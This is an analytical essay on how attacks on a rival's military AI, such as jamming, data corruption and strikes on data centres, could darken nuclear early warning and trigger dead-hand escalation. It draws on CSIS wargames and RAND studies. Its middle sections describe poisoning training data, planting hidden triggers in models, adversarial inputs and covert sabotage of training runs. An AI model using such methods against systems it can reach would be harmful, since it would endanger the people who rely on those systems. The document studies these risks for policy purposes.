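# Countering an Adversary's Military AI Without Blinding It: The Risk of Dead-Hand Escalation

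## The dilemma and the terms needed to follow it

Armed forces now find and strike targets through battle networks, which link sensors, communications, processing centres, decision-makers and weapons. Artificial intelligence does a growing share of the sorting and planning inside these networks, which gives an opponent a reason to attack it. Countering algorithms means degrading, deceiving or destroying the AI systems in a rival's battle network, or the data and computers they depend on. This carries a particular risk between nuclear powers, because a state may rely on parts of the same network to tell whether nuclear missiles are coming.

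Suppose that State A and State B, both nuclear-armed, are fighting over an island that belongs to an ally of A. B's missiles keep hitting A's ships because B's software compares satellite images with radar returns, picks out the ships and proposes a weapon for each one faster than any human staff could. To slow this down, A's commanders can jam the satellite links, feed the software false data or knock out the data centre where it runs. None of this takes a nuclear weapon, and it may save thousands of sailors. But B's general staff gets its warning of nuclear attack from some of the same satellites, over some of the same links. If that warning data stops arriving, the officers on duty will know that A has attacked something, but an operation to protect ships might look much the same to them as the opening of a nuclear first strike. B's leaders might wait, but they might also give field commanders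 the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or switch on a system that launches them if contact with the capital is lost.

Shared dependence of this kind exists in practice. General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, told senators in March 2026 that space systems had been critical to recent American operations, including the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. The US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, mentioned missile warning alongside real-time intelligence in its account of the testimony. An enemy trying to hamper such operations would have to consider targeting the same class of equipment that is used to detect missiles.

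Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games and described the dilemma in *Algorithmic Stability* (2024). They wrote that states will have to balance "countering adversary algorithms" against the danger of blinding the adversary and so setting off a "dead-hand" escalation spiral. Blinding a state means depriving it of the information it would use to tell whether it is under nuclear attack. A dead hand is an arrangement that launches, or hands over authority to launch, when leaders are cut off and signs of nuclear attack appear. The Soviet Union built the best-known one, Perimeter. In an escalation spiral, each side's protective step gives the other a reason to take a more dangerous one.

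The three authors concluded that intelligence services urgently need to learn where a rival uses AI, since an attacker who cannot tell which computers serve nuclear warning cannot deliberately avoid them. They also argued that algorithms that reduce uncertainty are likely to support deterrence. If so, disrupting those algorithms is harmful even when nuclear warning is untouched, because the rival then understands the crisis less well.

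### Second strike, warning and command

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that trusts its second strike can wait before launching, and its enemy gains little by hitting first. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and neither has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Ballistic missile submarines and mobile launchers are the hardest forces to find and therefore the most likely to survive a first strike.

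Surviving weapons are useless, though, if nobody can order their launch. Trinkunas and Lin note that cyber operations could, in principle, disconnect nuclear forces from their commanders or degrade the information that passes between them. Such operations would leave every warhead intact. An attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation is called a decapitation, and fear of it explains much of what follows.

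Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and analysis centres that detect missile launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that in the United States, software does part of the detecting and tracking while human operators interpret the incoming data. Warning gives leaders time to think. It also lets a state launch on warning, which means launching after its sensors detect an attack but before the warheads arrive. This option appeals most to a state that keeps missiles at fixed sites on land, where an incoming strike could destroy them. Trinkunas and Lin trace the American launch-on-warning posture to that weakness. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) estimates that leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning, whereas other nuclear crises might give them days or weeks.

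Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, also distinguishes two terms that writers often merge. Nuclear command and control is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising that authority, including people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications. American doctrine divides command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. Blinding a state first impairs its ability to monitor the situation, which in turn impairs its ability to decide.

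This enterprise is so large that an attacker would find it hard to avoid hitting part of it by accident. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could. Even the fullest descriptions omit some of them, and a foreign targeting officer working from intelligence reports would presumably miss more.

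A battle network has five layers, and each has a counterpart on the nuclear side.

| Layer | In a conventional strike | In nuclear warning and command |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites, radars and drones that find targets | Satellites and radars that detect missile launches |
| Communicating | Links that carry data and orders | Links that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to forces |
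| Processing | Data centres and software that turn raw readings into identified targets | Centres that sort real launches from false ones |
| Decision | Commanders, their staffs and planning tools | The head of state, advisers and the plans put before them |
| Effectors | Missiles, aircraft, ships and drones | Nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines |

Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, communications or processing between the two right-hand columns. Its extent varies by country, and Shanahan thinks the two are less clearly separated in some other nuclear states than in the United States. Attacking the processing layer is further complicated because, as players in the CSIS games noted, large data hubs often stand beside power and telecommunications plants, so a strike on a hub could look like an attack on civilians.

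### Where AI stands today

Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, and it shows that the use of AI is much further along in conventional operations than in nuclear ones. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which, according to Agahi, made targeting much faster. These uses belong to the processing and decision layers. For the effectors, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for the project two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

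*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of NC3. Agahi describes two early-warning projects. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not, and so reduce false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that human analysts might miss.

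How much of this counts as AI "in" nuclear command depends on where one draws the boundary. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought its arrival in neighbouring systems almost certain. The cybersecurity work already makes that judgement look dated. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American strategic nuclear forces, also said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, in the analysis of large data streams (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). Security software inside a nuclear network makes no decision about war, but an enemy who disables it has tampered with nuclear command, whether or not that was the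 aim.

According to the same speech, the previous commander looked forward in 2024 to AI enabling "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". That integration would make the military more efficient, but it would also make it harder for a rival to hit one set of capabilities without touching the other.

Governments keep AI out of one decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven nuclear-armed states, but none from Israel or North Korea. At a treaty conference in May 2026, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Russia told the same conference that human judgement plays a decisive role, under strict oversight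 by its highest leadership. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 placed ultimate responsibility on humans. India, Pakistan, Britain and France have made broadly similar statements.

The American, British and French pledges cover the steps that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself, but the joint statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024 covers only the decision to use the weapons. A leader who personally ordered their use because of a machine's mistaken warning would still comply with the joint statement. The nuclear powers also haven't agreed on what human control requires in practice, and the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major ones on how to put the principle into effect.

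Lawmakers have drawn a similar line. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft language that would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. A broader UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including those that incorporate AI.

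All of these commitments concern how a state uses its own machines and leave open what it may do to another state's. They also offer limited protection against a dead hand, because a system that passes launch authority to a few officers in a bunker still keeps a human in the loop.

### Three ways to be blind

"Blinding" can describe three different conditions, and a state may suffer one without the others.

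Loss of sight means that the sensors are gone or have stopped sending data. Trinkunas and Lin cite the anti-satellite weapons tests by China in 2007 and India in 2019 as a sign of the danger to surveillance from space. A government that has lost its warning satellites can still telephone its missile bases to order or forbid an attack, but it would be deciding without knowing whether missiles are in the air.

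Loss of contact is a failure of the links between leaders and forces. The leaders may see what is happening but be unable to tell anyone. This makes predelegation attractive, which means giving lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. A dead hand requires both that leaders are cut off and that there are signs of a nuclear attack. Loss of contact meets only the first condition.

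Loss of trust is harder to recognise from outside because data still arrive and the equipment appears to work, even though the people using it do not believe what they see. An adversary can cause this by corrupting an AI system's training data or, as Shanahan suggests, by fabricating a leader's crisis statements with deepfakes and manipulating the indicators that warning staff watch. Cutting communications may have a similar effect, since a model without new information keeps giving outdated advice.

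Disbelief can save lives when a warning is false. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it up the chain, as Keating (2026) recalls in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. But officers can also disbelieve good news. If B's officers know that A has been inside their software, a screen that shows an empty sky no longer reassures them, and A has no simple way to restore their confidence. Of the three conditions, disbelief seems the most closely tied to countering algorithms in particular, because bombs and jammers could always take away sight and contact.

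### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

Nuclear use is deliberate when leaders choose it for a purpose and have a broadly correct idea of what the enemy is doing. Blinding an adversary could lead to deliberate nuclear use without any misunderstanding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on US Strategic Command quotes a 2024 American definition of "strategic attack" that includes a "significant, high-consequence non-nuclear attack" with strategic-level effect. The destruction of a country's early-warning system could plausibly qualify. A president who answered it with nuclear weapons would be using them deliberately, in response to an attack that had really happened.

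Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that results from conventional operations whose effect on the other side the attacker neither intended nor foresaw. Even if B orders a launch deliberately, the escalation is inadvertent because A's planners wanted to protect some ships, not to persuade B that its deterrent was about to disappear. Trinkunas and Lin warn that an attack may be misread this way when the system attacked serves both conventional and nuclear forces, especially early in a war.

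Accidental use comes from malfunction, false alarm or human error, and can happen without any enemy operation. Trinkunas and Lin retell a case from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear set off the intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. Alerts spread to other bases in the region, and Volk airfield in Wisconsin sounded the wrong alarm, which announced the start of a war. An officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptor aircraft took off. Unauthorised use, in which someone launches without the right to do so, is a separate worry, and predelegation complicates it by giving more people that right.

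A dead hand does not fit neatly into any one category of escalation. B's leaders set it up deliberately, A triggers it unintentionally, and a faulty sensor might supply the sign of nuclear attack that meets its final condition. When the sequence began with a conventional attack on algorithms, "inadvertent escalation" describes it best, and that is the danger Jensen, Atalan and Macias had in mind.

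### The chain from algorithm to launch

For A's attempt to save its ships to end in a dead-hand spiral, several things have to go wrong in turn:

1. A attacks the algorithms in B's battle network, or the data, links and computers that feed them. A could choose to hit B's missiles and aircraft instead.
2. The damage spills over into nuclear warning or command. Whether it does depends on how much the two share and on how well A knows the layout.
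3. B's leaders draw an inference from the darkness. They have to conclude that a nuclear attack has begun or may be close, when they could also blame a technical fault or see a conventional operation for what it is.
4. B delegates or automates launch so that retaliation no longer depends on leaders who may soon be dead or out of reach. A state that made such arrangements in peacetime has taken this step before the crisis starts.
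5. A reacts to what it can observe of B's preparations. It may hold back. If it raises its own nuclear alert or strikes B's command posts to forestall a launch, B loses more of its sight and contact and has more reason to fear the worst.

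## Ways of countering an adversary's algorithms, layer by layer

State A can protect its ships without defeating State B's software directly. It can target anything the software needs: fresh readings, a trained model, working computers and people who act on its output. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) sorts the targets into data, algorithms and computing power. The study, written for the Atlantic Council think tank, drew on interviews and a closed workshop with policy specialists and scholars, who judged four actions most likely: blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, confusing algorithms with misinformation that fits no pattern, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Blinding sensors and damaging cables would leave the software itself intact.

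A's choice of layer determines what B's officers see afterwards. CSIS had the players in its crisis games name the layer they wanted to affect. The table gives the general pattern. Its last column is a rough judgement that assumes B's conventional and nuclear networks overlap.

| Layer | What A attacks | What B's algorithm receives | What B's operators see | Reversible? | Risk of darkening nuclear warning |
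|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites, radars, drones | Gaps, noise or false readings | Dead feeds, or objects that aren't there | Jamming yes, destruction no | Low if there are many sensors, high if there are few |
| Communicating | Radio and satellite links, cables | Late or partial data | An ageing picture, silence from distant units | Jamming yes, cut cables only after repair | High where warnings use the same links |
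| Processing | Data centres, their power and cooling, stored data and models | Nothing, or corrupted data | A dead system, or one that looks healthy | Outages quickly, corruption slowly | Highest where one centre serves both missions |
| Decision | Planning tools, staff, command posts | Misleading inputs | Bad advice, or advice nobody believes | Trust returns slowly | Sensors keep working, but leaders may misjudge what they report |
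| Effectors | Missiles, aircraft, ships, drones | Wrong positions, reports of losses | Missed targets, missing aircraft | Jamming yes, destruction no | Low, though B may lose nuclear-capable weapons |

### Sensing

A jammer overwhelms a receiver with noise, a spoofer supplies a false signal, a laser can dazzle a camera, and a missile can destroy the whole platform. Operators usually notice the gaps left by jamming and dazzling, but a good spoof gives them a plausible reading of something that doesn't exist. Kunertova sees an advantage in electronic warfare because its effects can be reversible and non-lethal, though the attacker needs range, power and detailed knowledge of the enemy's signals. Reversibility reassures A more than B, because A knows when it plans to switch the jammer off and B has to decide what the outage means before finding out whether it will end.

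The importance of one lost sensor depends on how many others remain. Schneider (2026) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that missile warning long relied on a few satellites that seldom did conventional work. Losing them would have been disastrous, but an enemy in a conventional war had little reason to attack them. Advanced militaries now draw on many overlapping sensors and increasingly use them for both missile warning and conventional operations. A hacker would need a separate way into each type of sensor to do serious damage, and software can discard one sensor's false readings because they conflict with the rest. AI can also produce a usable picture when some sensors are lost, so warning gets worse gradually instead of failing all at once.

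This is truer of the United States than of most nuclear powers. A state with only a few warning radars is closer to the old arrangement. If those radars also support its air defences, A has a reason to hit them.

### Communicating

Data travel to the software by radio relay, satellite link and cable, and Schneider rates some of these as easier to disrupt than others. Interfering with a radio relay is much like jamming in that the attacker has to be within line of sight, and moving relays are hard to follow. Satellite ground stations often stay in one place, which makes their links easier to disrupt. Cables are the most secure because an attacker needs physical access, although that is easier to get on the seabed than on a rival's territory.

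After a link fails, the software works from old data or from whatever sources it can still receive. Unless the display shows the age of each reading, operators may mistake old data for current data. If missile alerts use the same link, A could easily cut off nuclear warning by accident.

### Processing

A can disable a data centre by bombing it or cutting off its electricity or cooling. The software then stops working, and everyone who depends on it knows. Schneider expects outages caused by hackers to be short, because most such sites should have generators or manual backups. She infers that this kind of attack would mainly suit a state that is about to strike first and needs only a brief window, and is therefore unlikely to lead to inadvertent nuclear use. That inference seems too strong. A might want B's targeting software off for only a few hours while a convoy passes, and B's leaders,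 who know that a first strike would also need only a short outage, could easily conclude, wrongly, that one was coming.

A can also leave the centre running and corrupt the data and models inside it. Kunertova describes attackers who mislabel training data or plant hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They could also insert false data into the stream the centre is processing. The operators may notice nothing until a result turns out to be wrong. Recovery takes longer than starting a generator, because B's technicians have to work out which data and model versions they can still rely on.

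### Decision

Kunertova's experts rated humans as the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power the least vulnerable. People fall for personalised phishing, have biases that an enemy can exploit, and lose skills they hand over to machines. Under time pressure, they may also rely on a compromised recommendation without knowing what it was based on.

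Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, observed the opposite reaction in a tabletop exercise. Players advising the leader of a fictional state during a crisis trusted human sources more than machine ones. They often asked how they could be sure nobody had poisoned their data, especially when they relied on a single system that merged several data streams. The discussion also raised the possibility that leaders would distrust the system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

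Command posts belong to this layer too. Schneider describes them as scarce, thinly connected and built to pass orders in one direction. States accept this fragility because it helps prevent rogue officers from launching weapons. In her view, a cyberattack on these posts is the least likely to succeed, but a successful one would create the strongest incentive for deliberate nuclear use.

### Effectors

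Attacking the weapons is the most direct option. A can shoot down drones and missiles, jam their navigation or, with years of preparation, tamper with components before B buys them. B's planning software then receives reports of missed targets and lost aircraft, much as it would in any war, and the warning satellites keep working. But jamming is becoming less useful. Kunertova notes that it works only against platforms that communicate with one another, and that advances in machine vision let drones find their position by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. A would have to destroy such drones one by one, or stop B from finding out where to send them.

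Attacking a weapon that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead threatens B's second strike more than its early warning. Schneider observes that many nuclear states have fewer delivery platforms than in the Cold War, which encourages them to give one aircraft both missions. A crew on nuclear alert whose electronics suddenly failed would have to decide quickly whether this was a fault or the start of an attack.

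A nuclear weapon tailored to produce a strong electromagnetic pulse would damage several layers at once, because the pulse can disrupt or destroy electronics. A burst at high altitude can affect a whole continent, while the pulse from one below 30 kilometres reaches about 5 to 16 kilometres. Participants in Kunertova's workshop ranked using such a weapon as the most escalatory of seven possible responses to an AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region. They put electronic warfare at the mild end, alongside diplomacy, and thought that the target, the damage and the casualties mattered more than whether AI was involved. By that standard, jamming a link that carries missile warnings would be escalatory because of its target.

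### Why the shape of the network matters

Schneider bases her wider argument on percolation theory, which studies how networks fall apart as they lose nodes or connections. A network of many small nodes with several paths between them, such as the internet, can survive losing many nodes, while one with a few large hubs and few paths breaks down after far fewer losses. Militaries build hubs anyway because hubs are efficient and make control easier. Modernisation has spread out the sensors but concentrated the processing in a few large centres, so a state can now withstand losing a satellite more easily than losing a processing hub.

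She then asks whether the nuclear network shares its parts with the conventional one, which gives four cases. Large shared hubs carry the highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use, since an enemy fighting a conventional war has good reason to hit them and may not realise that nuclear warning depends on them. Large hubs that serve only nuclear forces carry the highest risk of deliberate use, because an attacker knows what it is hitting, can expect lasting damage, and may be tempted to blind its rival and strike first.

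When a network has many small shared nodes, no single target is worth much, but the complexity can produce unforeseen effects, and accidental use becomes the main danger. A network of many small nodes reserved for nuclear forces is the most resilient, but also the most expensive and least efficient. State B has large shared hubs, and its data centre handles both ship-hunting and missile warning. Moving its nuclear warning to a dedicated centre would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding but give a determined aggressor a clearer target.

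These are hypotheses from network theory, and Schneider does not test them on past crises. She calls several different attacks the most dangerous, which makes sense only if one separates harm from likelihood. An attack on command posts would do the most harm but would rarely succeed. When likelihood is included, corrupting trusted data is the most dangerous attack. Processing hubs take in large amounts of wireless data, and she expects attackers to get in more easily that way. A small alteration may be enough, because the less operators understand how an algorithm reaches its results, the more likely they are to doubt all of them after finding one error. A state that fears such attacks may put its forces on alert and pass launch authority down to them, and then even a minor fault could lead to an accidental launch.

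She also cites more comforting evidence. People have so far reacted to nuclear false alarms with great caution, especially when the cause was a cyber vulnerability. Studies of past cyber operations, wargames and surveys have not found that such operations make crises more violent, though most of this research is about cyber operations in general, not attacks on nuclear warning systems.

### What tests show about fooling military AI

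An adversarial attack makes small, calculated changes to an image that can cause a neural network to misread it. In a well-known example, the pattern on a 3D-printed turtle made a vision system classify the turtle as a rifle. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether an enemy could use such attacks in war. In its scenario, one side tries to hide a valuable asset while the other searches for it with camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. Software combines the three, and humans review each detection.

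One experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know. The team trained a simple network to sort small pictures into ten categories, which it did correctly 73 per cent of the time. An attacker with complete knowledge of the network cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the design, and had to build a substitute model, still cut it to 18 per cent. When the team blurred the substitute's training images to imitate a difference in sensors, the attack cut accuracy to 20 per cent. Zhang and colleagues considered accuracy of 8 or 18 per cent low enough to disrupt an operation.

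These attacks changed the pixels directly, but an enemy can rarely do that to a camera on somebody else's aircraft. It would have to break into the network first, and from there it could do something more destructive. Otherwise it has to put paint, stickers or reflective surfaces on the object itself. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American military AI than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are often impractical to deliver, and cheaper conventional methods may work better. Combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further.

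The percentages come from a toy problem and can't be used to predict how a fielded system would perform. The study also left decoys for later work, and they might suit A very well, since B would waste missiles on ships that don't exist. Merging data from different sensors makes the software harder to fool, but the players in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise feared poisoning most when they relied on a single merged picture.

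Other work suggests that attackers would usually go around the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that cyberattacks on the AI portion of a system are often more practical than mathematically crafted inputs, if the attacker has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. In a workshop described in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), RAND asked policy practitioners how to thwart an enemy that used AI to find nuclear forces, and they suggested attacking the sensors and communications rather than the AI.

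Fooling the targeting model alone would be the most precise attack, but it is hard to do in the field. A's practical alternatives affect sensors, communication links and computer networks, which may also serve nuclear warning.

Some of these obstacles may shrink. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, expects AI to help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale, though defenders gain speed as well. Repair is fairly quick once the victim understands what has happened. Zhang and colleagues allow days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to distribute a software update. Noticing the attack depends partly on luck. Leaders who have minutes to judge a missile warning can't wait for an attack to be noticed, understood and repaired.

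### Deceiving the AI that hunts missiles or warns of them

Successfully deceiving an adversary's AI does not always make nuclear war more likely. Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017, in which AI researchers and nuclear specialists looked ahead to 2040. The participants fell into three camps. "Complacents" doubted that AI would become good enough at the relevant tasks to upset the nuclear balance. "Alarmists" feared it would, or that rivals would believe it had. "Subversionists" focused on an adversary's ability to trick the AI, and thought this could be stabilising or destabilising.

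Fooling an adversary's software can lower or raise the risk of a nuclear launch, depending on what the software does. Suppose B keeps nuclear missiles on mobile launchers and A has software for finding them. If B is confident that it can fool this software, it can again trust that it could retaliate after an attack, so it has less reason to launch early. But if A believes it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that B's warning software would classify as harmless, A might think that a surprise attack could succeed and be more tempted to strike first.

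In both cases, what each side believes about the deception matters as much as whether it works, and neither side can safely test its belief. If B reveals how it hides its launchers, A's engineers will correct the software, but as long as B keeps the method secret, it can't be sure that they haven't already done so. The Subversionists' argument that such deception is stabilising therefore depends on a confidence that B can never fully justify, and A's hope of a disarming strike has the same weakness.

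Some of these methods leave little evidence for the target to find. Geist and Lohn point out that an attacker can manipulate a model's inputs without any access to the model. It can also influence the training data by behaving in ways that set a false precedent. For example, a state might move its missiles so often in peacetime that a rival's software comes to treat the movement as routine.

### Sabotaging a rival's computing power

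In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose sabotage at a much earlier stage, to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its owner might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. They argue that other powers would therefore disable such a project before it was finished, and that a state which expects this has little reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

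Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder of actions begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may blame bad luck. The higher steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building data centres underground, since these might take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To limit escalation, they recommend placing data centres far from cities, making the ladder clear in advance and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

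This emphasis on the ease of sabotage seems to contradict Kunertova's experts, who rated computing power the least vulnerable component. The difference may be partly that training and use are separate targets. Training a leading model takes a vast site that satellites can see, but the finished model may run on other machines, including small ones aboard a drone. Destroying the site would delay B's next model but might not affect the one guiding missiles at A's ships.

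Lonergan doubts that states can deter a rival from developing superintelligence. A state making a deterrent threat has to specify what it forbids, and nobody can yet describe a future superintelligence clearly or say which signs would show that a rival was close to building one. Perhaps no threat would dissuade states that expect an enormous advantage from it. She also questions the assumption that a state that develops a powerful model will manage to integrate it into its armed forces. Deterring particular uses of military AI seems more feasible to her. She concedes that credible threats to energy supplies, data centres and access to chips could affect a rival's calculations.

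The original proposal partly answers Lonergan by including inspections, which could supply some of the evidence she finds missing. States would first have to agree on limits, and AI systems could perhaps then carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complies. Her point about the size of the prize is less damaging to the proposal, because successful sabotage removes the prize as well as imposing a penalty.

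For nuclear warning, the harder problem is a military data centre that trains models, plans strikes and processes missile alerts. Disabling it would delay a dangerous project, but would also disrupt B's strike planning and missile warning. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) find that states' red lines for attacks on their AI infrastructure are unclear. They expect the risk of escalation to depend heavily on how integral the AI is to the rival's military capabilities. The more B's forces rely on the centre, the more A gains by attacking it, and the more likely B is to treat the attack as a threat to its survival.

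## The crisis game from which the warning comes

The warning about dead-hand escalation comes from a 2023 experiment by the Futures Lab at CSIS. In two tabletop exercises, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played through a crisis much like the one between State A and State B. The lab wanted to find out whether people handle a nuclear crisis differently when they don't know how much their rival relies on AI.

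The players advised Green State, which has a treaty with a small ally, Orange State. Orange has a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. CSIS invented the countries so that players would not simply act out their views of the United States and China. Inventing countries only partly prevents this. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) report in *Wargames as Data* that players in their own nuclear game treated a large unlabelled country at the top of the board as Russia.

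CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups, which met in separate rooms with a facilitator. Their briefing packets differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. The informed group learned how capable that AI was and that the two sides were about equal. The uninformed group knew that Purple used AI but not how Purple had built it into its decisions. Neither group knew that the organisers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever Green did.

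### From a maritime dispute to strikes on early warning

In the first round, players responded to the dispute by choosing three measures from a menu of 24. Six were diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic, and the organisers had graded them from 1 (least escalatory) to 6 (most escalatory).

Purple then fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, damaging a frigate, destroying an ammunition depot and killing as many as 20 Orange personnel, along with four military advisers from Green. Reports of jamming and hacking came in from both countries. Players now chose a military response, named which of the five layers of Purple's battle network they wanted to affect, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

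In the third round, Purple attacked across the whole region with conventional weapons. It hit Green's intelligence satellites and major early-warning radars, the airfields where Green kept most of its bombers and strike aircraft, and ports that supported its submarines. Green lost a tenth of its air and naval forces. Orange lost over 30 per cent of its combat power, and its leaders narrowly survived an assassination attempt. Purple threatened to widen the attacks, possibly with nuclear weapons, if Green struck back. The players again chose a response, a target layer and a risk rating.

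### How the two groups responded

| What CSIS compared | Informed group | Uninformed group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures | Several kinds combined | Several kinds combined | No |
| Round 1: strength of measures | 10 at level 1; 14 (36%) at level 3 | 4 at level 1; 23 (60%) at level 3 | No, for strength overall |
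| Rounds 2 and 3: layer attacked | Leaned towards processing and decision | Leaned towards effectors | No |
| Round 2: perceived risk | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
| Round 3: perceived risk | Conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces | No |
| Round 3: military response | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes | Yes |

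The only significant difference came in the last round, when the uninformed group hit back harder. Neither group's typical response crossed the nuclear threshold.

In the first round, both groups mixed diplomacy and other kinds of pressure instead of relying on force. CSIS reports that no player used only one kind of measure, but also that over 60 per cent of players in each group used several kinds. Both statements can be true only if the 60 per cent refers to something narrower, such as choosing three kinds.

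The informed group picked the weakest signals ten times and the uninformed group four times. These were mostly diplomatic and intelligence measures, which the players expected an AI-enabled battle network to notice. The uninformed group preferred mid-range signals, which let it probe Purple's abilities and resolve. CSIS found that the average strength of the signals was about the same in both groups, so the informed group was not milder overall and must have balanced its weak signals with some strong ones.

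### Why players chose their targets

A game with so few players can still be useful because of the reasons players gave for their decisions. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, argues that when organisers run a game only once or twice, how players decide is evidence as well as what they decide.

Informed players wanted to attack the decision layer to slow the crisis down. They thought that confusing the software that helped Purple's leaders analyse events would make Purple less able to retaliate at machine speed and give people time to intervene. They discussed new ways of spoofing such software. But Purple's leaders would have to make the same decisions with worse advice, and they might not use the extra time calmly.

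CSIS gives two accounts of how informed players treated the processing layer. It first reports that they preferred to target processing and decision, to deprive Purple of speed and an advantage in decision-making. It then reports that they wanted to limit attacks on processing because strikes on data hubs could kill civilians. Perhaps the first account describes the choices individuals entered and the second describes the discussion in the room. Players may also have considered the layer a valuable target but hesitated to bomb it. The difference between the accounts matters if the same data centres also handle missile warning.

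The uninformed players targeted weapons because they didn't know what disrupting Purple's algorithms would achieve, whereas destroying aircraft and missiles would certainly weaken Purple's ability to hit back. They considered cyberattacks but preferred physical strikes, which were quick and visible and could be limited to a few proportionate targets. However, Purple could see these strikes as an attempt to disarm it.

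Some of the uninformed players worried that an attack on the communications layer would make bad algorithms worse. By the third round everyone agreed that the two countries were at war, and the uninformed group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", which meant hitting hard enough to persuade Purple to stop. The informed group chose limited strikes to signal to Purple's leaders and their algorithms that a way out remained.

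Both groups also wanted more surveillance early in the crisis, even though Purple might misread it as preparation for an attack. The informed players were somewhat reassured because wars are rare and surveillance flights are common, so a model trained on past data should not predict war from a few extra flights. But this depends on how Purple's engineers tuned the system. They might have deliberately made it sensitive to rare events, because missing a real attack is far worse than raising a false alarm.

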